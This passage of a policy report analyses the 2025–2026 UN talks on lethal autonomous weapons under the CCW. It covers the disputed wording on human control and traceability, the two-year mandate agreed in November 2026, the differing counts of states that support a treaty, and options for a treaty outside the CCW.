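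The elements also have little legal weight. Shortly before their adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the same sentence may require less of Türkiye than of Austria.

### How the control clause changed

Human control was the most contested subject in the final week. The wording moved in one direction over nine months.

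| Version | Wording | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | The amount of control may vary with the situation, but the software should not significantly change its own mission |
| July 2026 | Still "human judgement and control", with a statement that this does not necessarily mean constant direct control | A launch after which nobody steers the weapon |
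| Chair's proposal in the final week | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect, provided people determine that the attack will be lawful | On Norway's reading, a single judgement before launch |
| Adopted on 4 September 2026 | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect | Control through design and settings, with no specific rule that a person must authorise changes to the mission |

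Delegations had substantive reasons for disagreeing about the order of the nouns. In a second United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel said that "human judgment and control" encourages people to read it as continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It argued that, in practice, people may exercise judgement through the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate. Pakistan replied that putting "human" before "judgement" but not before "control" might suggest that a machine can control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because another sentence made clear that human beings exercise the control.

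The phrase "directly or indirectly" covers both an operator who confirms each target and a commander who sets an area and a time limit and then has no contact with the weapon. Bangladesh and Nigeria worried that it would also cover people whose involvement is only nominal.

Delegations disagreed most about what happens if circumstances change after launch. For example, staff might see a family enter a square ten minutes after a commander has checked it and released a drone. Norway objected to the chair's proposal because it read the words "provided they determine" as making the commander's first check sufficient. It argued that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess the attack, and that they must be able to act on the new judgement. Pakistan similarly distinguished care from capacity, as a commander can take great care over launching a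 weapon that nobody can then call back.

Singapore thought a duty to give effect to human judgement throughout the operation would be impossible to meet. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that it wanted people to be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, and was not asking for constant control. That answer works well for the drone over the square, where there are minutes to spare, but helps less with air defence, because states would still have to agree on when the law requires a new judgement.

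The ICRC also accepted that the law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, as long as they control its effects in a particular attack. So neither Norway nor the ICRC was demanding that a person steer the weapon throughout, which was the requirement Israel and Türkiye most wanted to rule out. But both wanted limits that would restrict some weapons in practice, and Israel opposed several of those limits.

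Governments disagreed about a rule on changes to a mission. The December 2025 wording would have required states to ensure that a system could not significantly alter its own mission parameters "without human intervention". For example, if a drone searched a valley for rocket launchers and found none, a person would have had to agree before its software extended the search to the next valley, where nobody had checked for civilians. Israel objected that software may make lawful changes within limits that people have set, and proposed banning only changes that would violate the law. Türkiye was concerned about the effect on functions such as navigation and self-protection. Its statement on the afternoon of 4 September still referred to a paragraph on this subject. The group probably dropped the rule that evening, since Norway and France both said a week later that the final report contained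 no such requirement. A narrower rule, covering only the search area and the types of target, might have met both Israel's and Türkiye's concerns.

Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed control measures should be mandatory. Israel and Canada treated them as examples that a state may use where they fit, while the ICRC and Bangladesh wanted all of them to be mandatory. In den Bosch proposed an introduction that made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan accepted it, saying that if the measures could not be made mandatory, they should not be made optional either.

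The chair's proposal had also removed the number of attacks from the limits people can set, although it kept the broader phrase "scale of operation". Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for the number of attacks to be restored. Norway argued that a cap on attacks forces the weapon's users to authorise it again before it continues.

### Inspection, reporting and traceability

The elements do not appear to give outsiders any right to check an attack. The December 2025 draft included no inspectors or independent observers. It required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law, so armed forces or their governments would investigate themselves and would not have to publish the results. The draft also encouraged states to share their practices for legal reviews of weapons, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

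In den Bosch's summary of the final report mentions no verification measures either. In the transcript, France lists "verification measures" among the contents, but no other delegation mentions them. The phrase may be a translation error, because the French word *contrôle* can mean control or verification.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon attacked something and who set it up to do so. Brazil said that traceability, reliability and predictability had been mentioned in every earlier version, but the December 2025 draft contains none of these words. They had returned by 5 June, when, according to Ireland, the draft recognised the need for all three. On 3 September Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability in that day's draft. That same morning, In den Bosch said some delegations objected to terms with no agreed meaning in the law of war, apparently including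 these. By the following night, all three terms had been removed.

As a result, a state could follow the adopted elements without keeping any record of what its weapon detected. There would then be no detection record to seal, or for an investigator to request a year later. A traceability requirement would have obliged someone to make these records, although it would not by itself have let outsiders see them.

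Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code, training data or other proprietary technology. The United States and India favour voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons. These exchanges could spread good practice, such as retesting software after an update, but each state would decide what to disclose and could leave out its failures.

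### Two more years to "elaborate"

The Review Conference ran from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028.

Its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* does not name them but says the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. A mandate to negotiate would have suggested that governments were already working towards a treaty. Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards one, and Russia wanted the group to "remain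 a forum for discussions".

The new CCW mandate requires the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. This is stronger than the 2021 mandate, which referred only to possible measures. A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can lead to a treaty, as it did with the 2024 UN convention on cybercrime, but that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW mandate leaves the legal form open. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding treaty "is still open".

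UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss this deadline. Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate because they feared that armed forces would come to depend on autonomous weapons before states agreed on limits. The two-year mandate does not guarantee a result in 2028, since any party can block one.

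### The positions and their reasons

Opponents of a treaty argue mainly that existing law is enough. Russia says it sees no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. Israel adds that human control is a way of complying with the law, not a separate legal rule.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They said existing law does not require human control and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. By September, the United States was praising the consensus on "control and human judgment". It now wants a multi-year mandate, more meetings, and smaller groups to work out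 how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review.

Türkiye and India also want to protect their industries. Türkiye says that nothing in the report should limit legitimate research and production. India opposes any "stigmatization" of new technology and stresses that states face different threats.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China among the states calling for new law, but only on the use of autonomous weapons. Such a law would leave China free to develop and build them. In September 2026, China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" without saying what the mandate should contain. The Lieber Institute says China's approach preserves "a rhetorical commitment to human control" while leaving ample room for interpretation.

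Supporters of a treaty think general rules leave too much to each government. Austria wants legal clarity in place of a "myriad of national approaches". Brazil said another mandate merely to discuss the subject would be unacceptable. The ICRC thinks the September elements mostly repeat general law and lack the operational guidance that developers and users need. In its August working paper, it wanted a future treaty to add the ICRC's proposed limits on targets (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate others.

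States disagree about what existing law requires, which makes the claim that it is enough less convincing. Israel told the expert group that the law does not require a human determination in each use. Norway says people must make the judgements needed to keep each use lawful, and sometimes make them again after launch. A commander who followed Israel's reading might break the law as Norway understands it. The United States reasonably asked for more time to clarify how existing rules apply, but in doing so it conceded that they are not yet clear. A treaty would help only if its wording settled such questions. The September text passed partly because delegations that disagree about them could all accept it.

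### Why the counts of supporters differ

Campaigners and diplomats give very different numbers for the states that want a treaty, because they are counting different things.

| Date | Number of states | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 40 | Called for new international law, in China's case only on use |
| September 2025 | 42 | Said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft |
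| August 2026 | More than 70, including 66 CCW parties | Said they were ready to negotiate from the draft |
| September 2026 | 47 | Joined a statement that Brazil read out |
| October 2026 | 163 | Supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly |

The first count comes from Human Rights Watch, the second from the session described by Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and the third from the campaign itself, Stop Killer Robots (2026). The 66 parties are just over half of the CCW's 128, so they would have a majority if it decided by vote. The 47 figure is lower than 66 partly because the African parties made a separate statement through Algeria. Adding the groups together could count some states twice.

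The 163 states backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and decides by majority vote. The resolution calls on states to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December, and its resolutions do not create binding rules for weapons.

Many of the 163 governments are not CCW parties and so could not have joined the group of 66, but that explains only part of the difference. The UN has 193 members, and fewer than 70 of them are outside the CCW. Even if all of those supported the resolution, more than 90 CCW parties must have supported it too. At least two dozen CCW parties therefore backed the resolution's call for negotiations but were not on the campaign's August list. They may have changed their minds in the meantime, or found it easier to support a resolution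 than to commit to a particular draft in Geneva.

### A treaty without the major powers

States frustrated by the veto have other options. Panama mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, but that conference would adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Or a group of willing governments could invite others to join them. Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process in 2021, citing the treaties on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

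The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions from 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine is a party to the landmine treaty. The treaties have not kept these weapons out of a major war between states.

The landmine treaty has still had substantial effects. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and for several years its policy restricted them almost everywhere outside Korea. The treaty may have contributed to that restraint, though American forces also had less need for mines in the wars they fought. Support is weakest among states that fear invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because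 of the threat from Russia.

Singapore applied this concern to autonomous weapons, arguing that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" without the states with significant capabilities. South Korea and South Africa also warned against moving the talks elsewhere, even though South Africa wants negotiations. If the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye stayed out, the treaty would not cover the Harpy, the Kargu-2 or the Molniya unless a party had bought them. It could still stop parties from buying these weapons and make it harder for their allies to operate them from the parties' territory.

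Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. A mine left in a field is evidence against whoever laid it, and inspectors can count the mines in a warehouse, but a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose the target. A party that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have little evidence, and might keep an autonomous mode in reserve for its own weapons.

For that reason, a treaty among willing states would benefit from strong rules on evidence, which the expert group has found the hardest to agree on. The group could not even keep the word "traceability" in a non-binding text. Governments acting outside the CCW could require sealed records of every attack and let inspectors open a random sample and publish their findings. They would test this method on their own armed forces, most of which use few autonomous weapons, but they would learn whether it works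 and what it costs. They could do this while the expert group continues in Geneva, since the CCW does not prevent its parties from accepting stricter rules among themselves.
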